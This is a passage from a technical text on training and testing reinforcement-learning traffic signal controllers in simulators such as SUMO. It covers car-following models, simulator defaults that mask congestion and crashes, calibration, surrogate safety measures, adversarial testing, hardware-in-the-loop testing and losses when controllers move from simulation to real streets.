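$$v_{\text{new}} = \min\big(v + a\,\Delta t,\; v_{\text{safe}},\; v_{\max}\big) - a\,\Delta t\,\varepsilon\,\xi$$

The acceleration limit $a$ is 2.6 m/s² for an ordinary car, and $\Delta t$ is the length of the step. With a maximum speed of 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), the three candidates are 12.6, 11.6 and 13.9 m/s, so the car takes the lowest, which is the safe speed. The random part represents imperfect driving. At each step, $\xi$ (xi) is a new random number between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ (epsilon, unrelated to the one in epsilon-greedy) sets the strength of the effect, 0.5 by default. If $\xi$ is 0.4, the car loses 0.5 m/s and ends up at 11.0 m/s. It moves forward 11 m, and if the leader has stayed at 10 m/s, the gap shrinks to 14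 m.

A similar calculation stops cars at a red light, with the stop line in place of the leader. The random slowing matters at signals because it makes some queues start more slowly than others, as the truck that misled the controller did in the earlier example.

SUMO's current default refines this rule. Krauss's original equation contained a square root, which would have given 11.5 m/s in the example, and the simple version left it out because computers were slow at the time. Later developers found that the original equation could produce collisions with one-second steps and a firm limit on braking, so they replaced it with a version that accounts for the steps. By default, cars following one another in SUMO don't crash, which is convenient for measuring delay but a serious problem for measuring safety. Erdmann and Wagner also note that updating speeds takes only about a third of the computing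 time, with most of the rest going to intersections and lane changes.

### The training loop

The RL algorithm runs outside SUMO, in a separate program that controls the simulation through the Traffic Control Interface (TraCI). According to SUMO's *TraCI* page, the simulation waits after each step until the outside program triggers the next one.

The details of the training loop vary between projects. A typical example is RESCO, a set of standard tests from Ault and Sharon, in *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control* (2021), where a decision normally covers 10 seconds:

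1. The program reads the state, such as the number of queued vehicles in each lane and how long they have waited.
2. The controller picks the next phase from the permitted ones, sometimes at random.
3. The program sends the lamp colours to SUMO. If the phase has changed, the first 3 seconds are yellow.
4. SUMO advances by 10 seconds.
5. The program reads the new queues and waiting times and calculates the reward.
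6. The learning algorithm uses this experience to update the policy, either immediately or after collecting more.

At the end of the episode, the program reloads the scenario and starts again. A mask acts within step 2, before the controller picks a phase, while a post-posed shield checks the chosen phase after step 2 and before step 3.

TraCI can report the exact position and speed of every vehicle, so it is easy to train a controller on information that no real intersection could supply. Ault and Sharon let users choose which measurements a controller receives and from how far away. In their own comparison, the controllers received every available measurement within 200 metres of the signal.

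### How long training takes

SUMO's speed depends heavily on how much data the learning program requests. Its developers timed a scenario of Bologna with 9,000 vehicles, covering 83 minutes of traffic in 5,000 one-second steps. The simulation alone took 8 seconds, about 625 times faster than real time. When a Python program requested every vehicle's position at every step, the run took 90 seconds, or 56 times faster than real time. Subscribing to the positions, so that SUMO sent them automatically, reduced this to 42 seconds. A library called Libsumo avoids exchanging messages by running the simulation inside the learning program, and Müller and colleagues found it up to ten times faster.

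Researchers often report training in episodes instead of hours. The table converts some of their episode counts to time, assuming one-hour episodes and the slowest of the Bologna speeds. The street column is based on one peak hour of training per weekday, as in the earlier estimate of 20 weeks.

| Controllers | Episodes until stable | On the street | In one simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two deep Q-learning methods in RESCO | about 100 | 20 weeks | 2 hours |
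| Kwesiga and colleagues, one traffic pattern | under 500 | up to 100 weeks | up to 9 hours |
| Kwesiga and colleagues, three traffic patterns | about 1,250 | 250 weeks | 23 hours |
| Two other methods in RESCO | about 1,400 | 280 weeks | 25 hours |

The last column leaves out the time spent updating the neural networks. But a single intersection has far fewer vehicles than Bologna, so its simulation should run faster.

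Several copies of the simulation can also run at once. Kwesiga and colleagues used a group of computers, each running several copies of SUMO with its own copy of the policy. Each computer sent its experience to a central machine, which updated the policy and sent it back. The copies didn't have to wait for one another, so adding computers made training faster. With ten copies, the 23 hours in the table would fall to a little over two if nothing else slowed the process.

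### Resets, repeats and rare events

SUMO can save the complete state of a simulation and reload it later. A researcher could save the moment when 160 vehicles are queueing after a bad hour and start a thousand episodes from there, so that the controller learns to clear the queue. On the street, a similar queue would have to form again before each attempt.

Runs are also repeatable. According to SUMO's *Randomness* page, the random numbers are generated from a starting value called a seed, so the same version with the same inputs and seed should produce the same traffic. Two controllers can therefore be tested on the same vehicles, scheduled to depart at the same times, which makes comparing them much more efficient. In the earlier street example, delay varied by 10% from day to day, and detecting a 5% improvement took 63 weekdays under each policy. If heavy traffic in a run raises delay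 under both controllers, the difference between them might vary by only 3% from seed to seed, and about six pairs of runs would be enough.

One pair would still be too few. PTV Group, which makes the competing simulator Vissim, warns that small changes can have large consequences in a saturated network, as they do on real streets. If a slightly shorter green lets through one fewer vehicle per cycle, the leftover vehicles may form a queue that grows for the rest of the run. A controller that looks good with one seed may therefore just have been lucky.

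Researchers can create rare events in a simulator whenever they need them. A single setting multiplies traffic demand, and a program can close a lane or send an ambulance through every ten minutes. Pranger and colleagues blocked a highway in their Helsinki model, and Du and colleagues made drivers reckless, neither of which they could have done on a real road. However, researchers have to guess how people would respond. When a lane closes in SUMO, the number of drivers who turn off into side streets depends on assumptions about what they know and how patient they are.

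### Default settings that hide congestion

Some of SUMO's default settings can make a bad controller look better than it is. The program "teleports" a vehicle that has been stuck for 300 seconds, removing it from the road and putting it back further along its route. This stops one blocked junction from ruining a long simulation, but it also breaks up gridlock that would persist on a real street. A controller that causes spillback may therefore get a lighter penalty than it should.

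The standard trip report also leaves out vehicles that haven't finished their journeys. In the earlier example of one hour with too little green, 540 vehicles got through and 160 were still queueing at the end. The report would show an average queueing delay of about 7 minutes for the 540 and omit the other 160, although each of those would wait more than 10 minutes even if the green returned to normal straight away. If the queue filled the whole road, the report would also omit any vehicles still waiting to enter the network.

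Researchers can change all these settings. They can also report how many vehicles got through, as Lu and colleagues did, since a controller can't improve that number by leaving people stranded.

### Calibration and the GEH statistic

Calibration means adjusting a simulator until its flows and travel times match measurements from a real place. Engineers usually adjust the demand until the simulated counts are right, and the driver settings until queues form and clear at the right speed.

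The driver settings directly affect how much green time a road needs. Suppose cars leave a queue at a steady 10 m/s. With a reaction time of 1 second, the Krauss rule keeps them 10 m apart, and each car takes up another 7.5 m for its own length and the space it keeps when stationary. One car therefore passes every 1.75 seconds, or about 2,060 an hour. If the real lane discharges 1,800 cars an hour, or one every 2 seconds, a reaction time of 1.25 seconds would match it. The random slowing lowers the simulated flow, and therefore the reaction time needed to match the real lane, so in practice engineers find the right value by trial. With the uncalibrated 1-second setting, a queue of 20 vehicles clears in 35 seconds instead of 40, and the controller would learn to end the green too early.

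Erdmann and Wagner note that most of these settings have a physical meaning, so an engineer could in principle measure them. They suggest that adjusting the settings freely until the simulated traffic as a whole looks right may work better. However, two wrong settings may compensate for each other in the traffic used for calibration but not in other conditions, so engineers should also test the model against data from a day they left out of the calibration.

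A standard test for the counts is the GEH statistic, named after its inventor, the British transport planner Geoffrey E. Havers:

$$\text{GEH} = \sqrt{\frac{2\,(M-C)^2}{M+C}}$$

$M$ is the simulated flow and $C$ is the counted flow, both in vehicles per hour. If the simulator sends 500 vehicles an hour down a road where engineers counted 400, GEH is $\sqrt{20{,}000/900}$ = 4.7. A common guideline asks for a value below 5 at 85% or more of counted locations, so this road passes despite an error of 25%. The same percentage error on a road with a count of 2,000 vehicles an hour gives 10.5, which fails. The formula is designed to tolerate larger percentage errors on quiet roads, where counts vary by a larger percentage from day to day.

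Passing the test doesn't guarantee realistic delays. For the lane with 700 vehicles an hour and a capacity of 900, a simulated flow of 830 vehicles an hour has a GEH of 4.7 and passes, but it leaves spare capacity of only 70 vehicles an hour instead of 200. Any queue left over from a busy few minutes would take almost three times as long to clear. Counts can also understate demand on an overloaded road, because a detector at the stop line registers only the vehicles that get through. Engineers therefore need to compare travel times and queues as well.

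### A detailed model of one intersection

LemgoRL is the simulation in which Müller and Sabatelli trained their masked controller. Müller and colleagues built it as a step towards running an RL controller at the real intersection in Lemgo, which is known for congestion. They counted the traffic there in five-minute periods from 15:00 to 16:10 on one afternoon. They recorded cars, motorcycles, trucks, trucks with trailers, buses and bicycles separately by direction, and also counted pedestrians. From these counts they calculated the probability that each kind of road user appears in any given second, so the traffic varies slightly between 70-minute episodes of the same rush hour. The simulated buses follow the local timetable.

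The signal logic is unusually realistic. Traffic engineers programmed the rules in LISA, a commercial package that cities use for real signals. The RL controller requests a phase once a second, the usual interval for German signal equipment, and the LISA program either starts the change or keeps the current phase. The same logic could run at the roadside, so the controller wouldn't have to adapt to different rules there.

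The model's detectors provide much less information than TraCI could. They cover 45 metres of road on three approaches and 30 metres on the fourth, similar to a camera. Forty-five metres holds about six vehicles per lane, so the controller can't distinguish a queue of six from a queue of thirty. The reward uses the same detectors, so vehicles further back add nothing to the queue penalty, although the time the first vehicle has waited still counts. Even this view exceeds what the real intersection provided. Müller and colleagues noted that its existing sensors were insufficient and that it would need additional cameras or radar.

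One afternoon of counts is also a narrow basis for training. The random variation changes the arrival times of individual vehicles, but it doesn't produce a morning peak or the traffic on a day when a parallel road is closed.

### Cologne and Ingolstadt in the RESCO benchmark

Before RESCO, most researchers tested their controllers on road networks they had designed themselves, which made results hard to compare. For RESCO, Ault and Sharon took existing SUMO models of two German cities, Cologne and Ingolstadt, with real street layouts and calibrated demand. From each model they extracted one intersection, a corridor of several signals, and a congested district.

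They compared four RL methods. IDQN gives each signal its own deep Q-learning controller, and IPPO does the same with PPO. The other two are designed to coordinate signals. MPLight uses one network for all the signals and rewards it for balancing the queues on either side of each intersection. FMA2C adds managers that set goals for groups of signals.

Ault and Sharon first tested their versions of MPLight and FMA2C on synthetic grids like those in the original papers. Both roughly matched or beat the published results, and on one grid FMA2C improved on IDQN by 44%. The results for the real cities were very different. The table shows average delay in seconds.

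| Scenario | IDQN | IPPO | MPLight | FMA2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingolstadt, one signal | 21 | 20 | 28 | 25 |
| Ingolstadt, corridor | 31 | 31 | 48 | 49 |
| Ingolstadt, district | 60 | 68 | 78 | 90 |
| Cologne, one signal | 26 | 55 | 29 | 30 |
| Cologne, corridor | 24 | 22 | 84 | 25 |
| Cologne, district | 22 | 21 | 60 | 33 |

FMA2C had 52% more delay than IDQN in the Ingolstadt district, and MPLight had three and a half times as much delay as IDQN in the Cologne corridor. Ault and Sharon suspect that MPLight struggled because it used the same neural network for intersections with very different layouts. This weakness would not show up on an invented grid, because all its intersections look alike.

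The figures come from each method's best training episode, so they overstate the performance of methods that don't sustain it. MPLight's average delay in the Ingolstadt district later rose above 200 seconds, and IPPO failed to settle on a good policy in two scenarios. In the last ten episodes, IDQN beat the others in every scenario except the Cologne district.

The comparison isn't entirely neutral. The winning version of IDQN came from Ault's own earlier work, and the researchers didn't tune any method to the individual scenarios, so the other methods might have done better with tuning. But a city would want a method that works without weeks of tuning at every junction. The results are good evidence that a ranking from an invented grid can reverse on a real street layout, even in the same simulator.

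### Other simulators

Vissim (made by PTV Group in Germany), Aimsun (made by the Spanish company Aimsun) and TransModeler (made by the American company Caliper) are commercial simulators that also move each vehicle individually. Their driver models differ. In Vissim, drivers react only once a gap or a difference in speed becomes large enough to notice. Aimsun uses a safe-speed rule by Peter Gipps, on which Krauss's rule builds.

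Researchers have also trained RL signal controllers in Vissim and Aimsun. A city may already own a calibrated model in one of these programs, and using it would save months of work. SUMO's main advantages for RL are that anyone can inspect and change its code, and can run fifty copies at once without extra licences.

CityFlow is an open-source simulator released in 2019 specifically for RL. Its developers reported that it ran more than twenty times faster than SUMO, which helps when training takes thousands of episodes. Ault and Sharon object that transport engineers haven't tested it thoroughly, and that the claim of matching SUMO's results is based on simple grids. They also found little evidence that its popular Manhattan scenario represents real traffic.

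### A full eight-phase controller in 2026

Kwesiga and colleagues reduced delay by 11% to 32% compared with optimised actuated control, a good example of what a simulator can currently establish. They trained one version of their eight-phase controller on a single traffic pattern and another on three, then compared both with actuated control in ten two-hour runs. They excluded the first 15 minutes of each run, while traffic built up.

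Through traffic had 11% to 14% less delay on the main street and 28% to 32% less on the side street. The reductions for left turns were mostly in between. If the main street carries most of the vehicles, as it usually does, the reduction for the average driver is nearer the bottom of the overall range than the middle.

The researchers also chose traffic levels at which a better controller can make a difference, from 50% to 105% of the intersection's capacity. In lighter traffic, the minimum green times largely determine the timing. In heavier traffic, nearly every phase runs to its maximum, so any controller behaves much like a fixed-time plan. A real signal spends many hours of the week outside this range, so its average saving over the week would be smaller.

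The RL controller also had the advantage of being trained and tested in the same simulator. Kwesiga and colleagues trained it for thousands of simulated hours in SUMO, with the same default drivers as in the test. They optimised the actuated signal in Synchro, a widely used timing program with its own traffic formulas, and then ran the result in SUMO. Part of the RL controller's lead may therefore come from being tuned to SUMO's simulated drivers, and that part could disappear at an intersection with real ones.

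## Can a simulator show that a controller is safe?

A simulator can show that a controller is unsafe, but it gives only weak evidence that one is safe. SUMO's default drivers follow the Krauss rule, which keeps them from hitting the car ahead, and other default settings stop them from running red lights or blocking junctions. Crashes and gridlock are among the main reasons not to train controllers on real streets, yet a controller that would cause them in real traffic could run for thousands of simulated hours without a recorded crash.

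### Collisions

SUMO treats a crash mainly as a sign that something is wrong with the model. According to SUMO's *Safety* page, the program registers a collision when the gap between two vehicles on the same road falls below a minimum, normally 2.5 metres, even if they don't touch. It then moves the rear vehicle to the next road on its route. A real crash might close a lane for an hour, but a simulated one barely delays other drivers, and a reward based on queue length could even improve slightly because one vehicle has left the queue.

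For a traffic signal, the crashes that matter most happen inside the junction, and SUMO doesn't check for those unless the user turns on an option. If a faulty controller gave two crossing roads a green light at the same time, two cars could overlap in the middle of the junction without SUMO recording a collision under its default settings. A result of zero collisions is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the researchers say which checks were on.

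A yellow light that is too short makes simulated drivers brake hard, which sometimes causes a rear-end collision. A car travelling at 50 km/h that is 15 metres from the stop line when the light turns red has to brake at 6.4 m/s² to stop in time, well above SUMO's normal deceleration of 4.5 m/s². A reward based only on reducing delay doesn't directly penalize this braking. But SUMO prints a warning about emergency braking, so researchers can compare controllers by counting these warnings.

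### Red lights and impatient drivers

SUMO's *Definition of Vehicles, Vehicle Types, and Routes* lists a setting that lets drivers enter an intersection for some time after the light turns red, but it is off by default. Drivers who are too close to stop continue through yellow, and no one deliberately runs a red light. A controller that turns the light yellow 120 times an hour will therefore cause no more deliberate red-light violations than one that does so 60 times. If drivers on a real street responded to an erratic signal by running it, the simulation would not show it.

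Default drivers also never ignore a vehicle that has right of way, but they grow more impatient as they wait, up to a maximum after 180 seconds. They will then use any gap that avoids a collision, even if another driver has to brake as hard as possible. This helps a controller that leaves left-turning drivers waiting for gaps in heavy traffic, because the drivers become more able to get through the longer they wait and never misjudge a gap.

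By default, simulated drivers in SUMO also try to keep the junction clear by waiting at the stop line when the road ahead is full. Real drivers often follow the car in front and get stuck in the junction, where they block the cross street as well. A controller that causes spillback may therefore hold up one road in SUMO but two in real traffic.

Researchers can change all these settings, as Du and colleagues did for SafeLight, but they must then choose how often drivers misbehave. Measured rates of red-light running at the intersection would be better than a guess, although they would reflect how drivers behave at the old signal.

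### Pedestrians

Many simulated networks contain no pedestrians. If a network has pedestrians but no crossings, the pedestrians jump from one side of the junction to the other, so they don't conflict with traffic there. If it has crossings, SUMO prevents vehicles from driving over them while people are on them, according to its *Pedestrians* page. Jakob (2020) told a user in *Pedestrian Collision in SUMO* that drivers also try to brake for people who cross on red. If a vehicle does hit a pedestrian, SUMO prints a warning, and the vehicle and pedestrian both continue.

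Crowding can also make simulated pedestrians stop obeying the signal. If a pedestrian can't move for 300 seconds, or for 10 seconds on a crossing, SUMO marks them as "jammed". Jammed pedestrians walk on at a quarter of their top speed regardless of what is in the way, and SUMO registers no pedestrian collisions for them until the way ahead is clear. When a user asked in May 2026 why crowds near signalised crossings were moving onto the road on red, Jakob (2026) replied in *Pedestrian accumulation and spillback from auto-generated walking areas* that jammed pedestrians ignore all obstacles, including traffic lights.

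A controller that gives a busy crossing too little green can benefit from this. As the crowd builds up, some people cross on red, which shortens the pedestrian queue without adding any recorded collisions. People walking slowly across the road also hold up cars, which offsets some of the benefit. But a researcher who looked only at average waiting times could easily miss the illegal crossings.

### Teleported vehicles

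Teleporting can hide very long waits as well as gridlock. SUMO applies its 300-second limit to the first vehicle at a junction and counts any time that vehicle spends below 0.1 m/s. If the next road has no room, the vehicle travels invisibly along its route at the average speed of the traffic until the program finds a space or the route ends.

A completely blocked lane therefore still loses about 12 vehicles an hour, or one every five minutes. If queues around a block have locked four junctions, each held up by the queue from the next, removing a single vehicle may get traffic moving again. On a real street, the queues would stay until police or patient drivers cleared them.

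The same rule can make a controller that never serves a side street look better than it is. In the earlier example, the controller scored best by leaving a single car at a red light indefinitely. SUMO's description exempts scheduled stops from the rule but not red lights, so the program would remove the car after five minutes. The longest wait in the results would then be about five minutes, even though the controller never stopped traffic on the main road to let the car through.

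Lara, a SUMO user who simulated a morning rush hour with 50,000 vehicles and people, reported 1,155 teleports. SUMO attributed 521 of them to a full road ahead, 452 to vehicles that found no gap in priority traffic, and 182 to vehicles stuck in the wrong lane. The total excludes collisions, because Lara had turned off teleporting for them. It is small compared with 50,000, but the teleports occur where congestion is worst, so they could change the ranking of two controllers. Researchers can also turn off teleporting for gridlock, but if the network's lanes are badly modelled, traffic may then stop under any controller. Leaving it on and reporting the number of teleports next to the delay is often more practical.

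### Time to collision and post-encroachment time

Because crashes are too rare to count, traffic engineers often count near misses instead. They call these statistics surrogate safety measures. The most common one is time to collision (TTC), which is the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. For a car following another, it is

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{g}{v - V}$$

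where $g$ is the gap between the bumpers, $v$ is the speed of the car behind and $V$ is the speed of the car in front. A car travelling at 14 m/s, 9 metres behind one at 8 m/s, is closing the gap at 6 m/s, so its TTC is 1.5 seconds. If the car behind is no faster than the one in front, TTC is undefined because they won't collide.

The danger of a 1.5-second TTC depends on how soon the driver reacts. If the driver brakes at once, gentle braking at a steady 2 m/s² is enough to avoid a crash. A driver who takes a second to react uses up 6 of the 9 metres and then has to brake at 6 m/s². The U.S. Department of Transportation describes past studies that sorted near misses into three groups by TTC, with up to 0.5 seconds rated high, 0.5 to 1.0 medium, and 1.0 to 1.5 low, which puts this example at the mild end of the scale.

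Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one vehicle leaving the area where two vehicles' paths cross and the other entering it. If a left-turning car clears the oncoming lane at 10.0 seconds and an oncoming car reaches the same spot at 11.2 seconds, the PET is 1.2 seconds. PET measures how close the vehicles actually came, while TTC is a prediction that assumes nobody reacts. A driver who brakes hard to avoid a left-turning car may therefore have a very low TTC but a comfortable PET.

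SUMO can calculate both time to collision (TTC) and post-encroachment time (PET). By default, it logs an encounter as a conflict if TTC falls below 3 seconds or PET below 2 seconds, according to its *SSM Device* page. The device currently covers only vehicles, so its results won't show whether a controller endangers pedestrians. It also treats all crossing lanes as meeting at right angles and ignores sideways conflicts between vehicles in neighbouring lanes.

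These measures describe what simulated drivers do, so they depend on how cautious those drivers are. In the example with a TTC of 1.5 seconds, a driver following the simple Krauss rule with default settings would have started slowing at a gap of about 31 metres, when TTC was still over 5 seconds. Distracted drivers cause many of the near misses on real roads, but SUMO has no distracted drivers unless the researcher adds them.

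### Simulated conflicts and recorded crashes

Surrogate measures are useful only if sites with more simulated conflicts also have more real crashes. The Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) tested this on 83 intersections in British Columbia by comparing the conflicts in Vissim simulations of the morning peak with crash records. The number of conflicts explained about 41% of the variation in crashes between intersections, while a conventional model that used only traffic volumes explained 68%.

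A traffic count was therefore the better predictor. But a city can't use it to choose between two controllers for the same intersection, because the volume is the same under both. Researchers still use simulated conflicts because those can differ between controllers. The study doesn't show whether that difference is reliable, since it compared different intersections and didn't test whether changing the signal timing at one intersection changes conflicts and crashes together.

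The study also found that the simulation produced too few conflicts between crossing vehicles, such as a left-turning car and oncoming traffic. This gap is especially serious for signal control because the signal largely determines which vehicles cross paths and when, while rear-end conflicts depend mostly on how drivers follow one another.

*Identifying if VISSIM simulation model and SSAM provide reasonable estimates* compared simulated conflicts with observed ones, using 80 hours of data from ten signalised intersections. After careful calibration, the match was reasonable for rear-end conflicts and for total conflicts, but poor for conflicts that began with unexpected manoeuvres, such as illegal lane changes. A simulator can only reproduce the kinds of driver error that its developers have modelled.

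A large increase in simulated conflicts is a good reason not to install an RL signal controller, but a small decrease is much weaker evidence for installing it. Including these measures in the reward is also risky, because training will then favour any behaviour that reduces them. Stationary vehicles have no conflicts, so a controller with a large enough penalty for short times to collision could score well by holding long queues at red lights.

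### Searching for dangerous traffic

Ordinary tests can also miss failures because they cover too few traffic conditions. For example, Kwesiga and colleagues trained one controller on a single traffic pattern. An engineer who tested it only on that pattern would have missed its weakness when the pattern changed.

In *Safety testing and enhancement of urban traffic signals for safe deployment*, Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026) automated the search for patterns of traffic demand that lead to dangerous conflicts. They trained a second RL program, the adversary, to attack the signal controller in a virtual traffic environment. The adversary treats the controller as a black box, so an engineer could test any controller without knowing how it works inside.

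An adversary with complete freedom might find only absurd cases, such as ten thousand cars arriving from a side street in an hour. The researchers therefore combined the severity of the conflicts with the likelihood of the traffic pattern, which they estimated from over 11 years of traffic volumes recorded at real signals. In its simplest form, a risk measure of this kind is

$$R = \sum_d P(d)\, S(d)$$

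where $P(d)$ is the probability of demand pattern $d$ and $S(d)$ is the severity of the conflicts it produces. Suppose a surge after a football match occurs in one hour out of 1,000 and has a severity of 50. It adds 0.05 to the risk. An ordinary evening pattern that occurs in one hour out of five, with a severity of 1, adds 0.2. The controller's behaviour on ordinary evenings then deserves attention first, although the surge looks much worse.

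When a controller did badly, the researchers trained it further on the dangerous patterns the adversary found, without changing its design. This consistently reduced the expected risk, and it worked significantly better than extra training that did not target those patterns. Traffic efficiency fell by a slight to modest amount. The researchers propose that every AI-based controller should have to pass the test before a city installs it.

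Such a gate would be useful, but passing it wouldn't prove that a controller is safe. The adversary searches over traffic demand, so it could miss a failure that appears only when a driver runs a red light. It may also miss a dangerous demand pattern. The severity score is a surrogate measure, with the weaknesses that the British Columbia study found. Engineers should at least run a new search after retraining, because fixing the known failures can create new ones.

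A test based on historical volumes also does not account for future changes in traffic. A pattern that occurs once in 1,000 hours would appear about 96 times in 11 years of complete data, which is enough for a reasonable estimate. But a new pattern caused by a shopping centre that opens next year would get little or no weight, because it is not in the data.

### Connecting a real controller

All the tests so far replace the roadside equipment with software. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect a physical signal controller to simulated traffic. The controller sets when the lights change, and the simulated vehicles respond. The State of Oregon's *HILS Instruction Manual* recommends this method because a simulator's built-in signal may lack a real controller's more advanced functions, and because finding errors is cheaper in a laboratory than on the road.

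Researchers in Minnesota used it as a step between simulating and field-testing max-pressure control, a conventional method closely related to the back-pressure policy in Lu and colleagues' experiments. CTS's *Smoother traffic flow through better signal timing* reports that they first simulated seven intersections in Hennepin County, where the method substantially reduced delay. Before any field test, they wanted to check that the method worked safely with the county's controllers. Minnesota Transportation Research's *refining max pressure traffic signal control to improve traffic flow* (2025) reports that they successfully ran it on a commercial controller, using the geometry and traffic data of a real intersection.

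RL is harder to connect, because a standard controller expects a timing plan and an RL policy issues a new command every few seconds. Zhang, Zachár and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Real-Time Phase Control in Traffic Signal Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation*, built software that translates between the two. They tested it with SUMO and an Econolite Cobalt controller in a laboratory cabinet. Each change of phase works as follows:

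1. The control program reads the simulated traffic and picks a pair of phases.
2. The translating software checks the pair against a table of conflicts and sends a request to the controller.
3. The controller ends the current green and runs its own yellow and all-red intervals, here 3 and 2 seconds, before starting the new green.
4. The software reads the state of the lights ten times a second and passes it to SUMO.
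5. Once the lights match the request, the software accepts the next command.

The software took less than a millisecond on average to process a command. In the one change shown in detail, the controller took another 7.5 milliseconds to acknowledge the request. The change itself kept the software occupied for much longer, about 5.2 seconds, and the software drops any command that arrives during that time. This didn't matter in the tests with a fixed interval, where the program made a decision every 10 seconds. But a policy that had learned to make a request every second would lose about five requests at each change, and its performance could suffer if it had trained in a simulator where every request took effect.

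The software also watches for three faults: the controller stops replying, a change takes more than 10 seconds, or the simulation falls behind real time. In each case, the software stops sending commands until another program tells it to recover. The controller keeps running, but in this set-up it gets requests for green only from the software. On a street, the light might then stay green for one road until somebody noticed, so a city would need to add an automatic return to ordinary actuated control.

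In the published description of the conflict table, a 1 marks two phases that conflict, but the ones actually mark the pairs that can safely run together. A check that followed this description would reject all four pairs used in the experiment and accept some that give crossing roads green at once. The experiment ran normally, so the mistake is probably only in the text. The hardware test would have shown it immediately if it had been in the program.

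Hardware-in-the-loop testing can reveal lost messages, mislabelled phases, and minimum greens that are longer in the controller than in the simulator. It can't reveal how people will react to the signal, because SUMO still simulates the drivers. It also doesn't test the cameras and wire loops at the intersection if the control program reads perfect queue lengths from the simulator. Zhang, Zachár and colleagues' experiment covered a single intersection and couldn't find wiring faults, because the cabinet had no lamps attached.

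A physical controller also runs in real time, which makes this method impractical for most training. Kwesiga and colleagues' controller needed 1,250 one-hour episodes for three traffic patterns. Running those episodes on a physical controller would take 52 days without a break, compared with about a day in one ordinary simulation. Engineers would normally train the policy in software, then use the physical controller for a much shorter series of tests.

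## How much is lost when a controller moves from simulator to street?

A controller that works well in its simulator can do much worse on a real street. Researchers call the difference the sim-to-real gap. For a measure $m$ such as average travel time, it is

$$\Delta = m_{\text{real}} - m_{\text{sim}}$$

If trips take 120 seconds in the simulator and 150 on the street, the gap is 30 seconds. A city can measure this gap directly only after installing the controller, so researchers usually estimate it by moving the controller to a second simulator that differs from the first in known ways. In Sim2Signal, the broadest test of this kind so far, Al Rafi and colleagues found losses ranging from a few seconds to near-total gridlock.

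### Four kinds of mismatch

Sim2Signal divides the gap into four parts, one for each part of the Markov decision process.

The observation gap arises when real detectors provide less information than simulated ones. A camera that covers 50 metres of road can't detect the end of a 200-metre queue. Detectors also break down. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway loop detectors in which 25% reported no data, and the rest missed 29% of their measurements on average.

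The action gap occurs when the signal doesn't carry out the controller's request, or carries it out late. Some cities show drivers a countdown, for example, and a change can take effect only when the countdown ends. A request may also break local rules about which phase can follow which.

The transition gap is the difference between how traffic responds to a signal in the simulator and how it responds to the same signal on the street. For example, drivers pull away more slowly on a wet road, so a 20-second green lets fewer cars through than it did in training.

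The reward gap is a difference in goals. Engineers may train a controller to shorten queues and then install it in a city where officials also care about emissions and near misses, which the simulator couldn't measure.

### SUMO in the role of the street

Al Rafi and colleagues trained their controllers in CityFlow, the fast simulator built for RL, and used SUMO as the "real" world. They built two networks from each of five places (Tempe and Bullhead City in Arizona, Cologne and Ingolstadt in Germany, and Hangzhou in China), one with a single signal and one with several, up to 16. They first calibrated the two simulators until average travel times under the same policy differed by no more than about 19 seconds. They then introduced 33 mismatches, such as a particular delay or level of detector noise, and measured the effect of each.

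The study tested two RL controllers: an ordinary deep Q-learning controller and PressLight, which is rewarded for balancing the traffic on either side of an intersection. It also tested 18 remedies, each on the mismatches it was meant to address. Every remedy started from the same pretrained policy and could use up to 300 further one-hour episodes, at most 100 of them in the "real" simulator.

### Seconds lost

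The table shows how much the average trip lengthened when the deep Q-learning controller moved to SUMO without any remedy. For comparison, average trips in the training simulator took between 30 and 355 seconds, depending on the network. The table omits the reward gap because travel time doesn't measure it.

| Mismatch | Median loss (s) | Smallest and largest loss (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Requests take effect 20 to 60 seconds late | 466 | 108 and 2,053 |
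| Detectors cover only 10 to 100 metres | 322 | 4 and 2,373 |
| Random errors in detector readings | 102 | 6 and 1,331 |
| Different driving, rain or snow | 76 | 14 and 2,069 |
| Some detectors stuck at zero | 69 | 7 and 2,381 |
| Restricted phase changes | 61 | 11 and 1,759 |

Late actions hurt performance the most, but this ranking depends partly on the settings the researchers chose. The shortest delay they tested was 20 seconds, or two decisions. A five-second delay might well have hurt performance less than a bad detector did.

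Losses also varied enormously around the medians from one intersection to another. When detectors covered only the last 100 metres of road, the controller in Ingolstadt lost 6 seconds, no more than the difference left after calibration. At the single intersection in Bullhead City, average travel time rose from 118 to 2,333 seconds, and only 81 vehicles finished their trips in the hour, compared with about 1,370 under the best adapted policy. Losses tended to be larger on congested networks, although the single intersection in Tempe, one of the most congested, had one of the smallest losses.

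A city would want to know whether the transferred controller is still better than a conventional one. Sim2Signal includes a crude fixed-time plan that gives every phase 30 seconds; a well-designed plan would have been a stronger baseline. The plan runs on its own clock without detectors, so detector faults and delayed requests don't affect it. The RL controller had shorter travel times than this plan on all ten networks in normal conditions, but longer travel times on all ten with a 20-second delay.

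For weather, the travel-time gap overstates the controller's failure, because snow slows traffic under any controller. In Cologne, snow raised average travel time at the single signal from 55 to 304 seconds under the RL controller, but also from 114 to 290 seconds under the fixed-time plan, which involves no learning. The researchers would have needed to compare the transferred policy with one trained in snow to separate the loss from transferring the policy from the slowdown that snow causes anyway.

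### Predicting the delayed state

Delay is the worst problem in the table but also one of the easiest to fix. Suppose the controller makes a request every 10 seconds and each request takes effect after 20 seconds, so two earlier requests are always waiting. If 12 vehicles are queued on the north-south road and both waiting requests are for north-south green, most of those vehicles will be gone before a new request takes effect. A controller that uses only the current queue will request north-south green again, and the signal will turn green for an almost empty road.

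A method called Delayed-Q chooses for the traffic that will be there when the request takes effect:

1. The program learns a forward model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action.
2. It applies the first waiting request to the current state. If one vehicle leaves every 2 seconds and none arrive, 10 seconds of green reduces the queue from 12 to 7.
3. It applies the second request to that predicted state, which leaves 2 vehicles.
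4. The controller picks the best action for a queue of 2.

A related method, PRLight, predicts the traffic at the end of the countdown in a single step and also uses information from neighbouring signals.

For the deep Q-learning controller, Delayed-Q cut the median loss from 466 to about 60 seconds, and PRLight did about equally well. Training with the delay but still choosing actions from the current traffic helped much less, with a median loss of about 350 seconds. The methods always assumed a 20-second delay but still worked fairly well when the true delay was 60 seconds. With a 60-second delay at the single intersection in Tempe, Delayed-Q cut the loss from 607 to 109 seconds.

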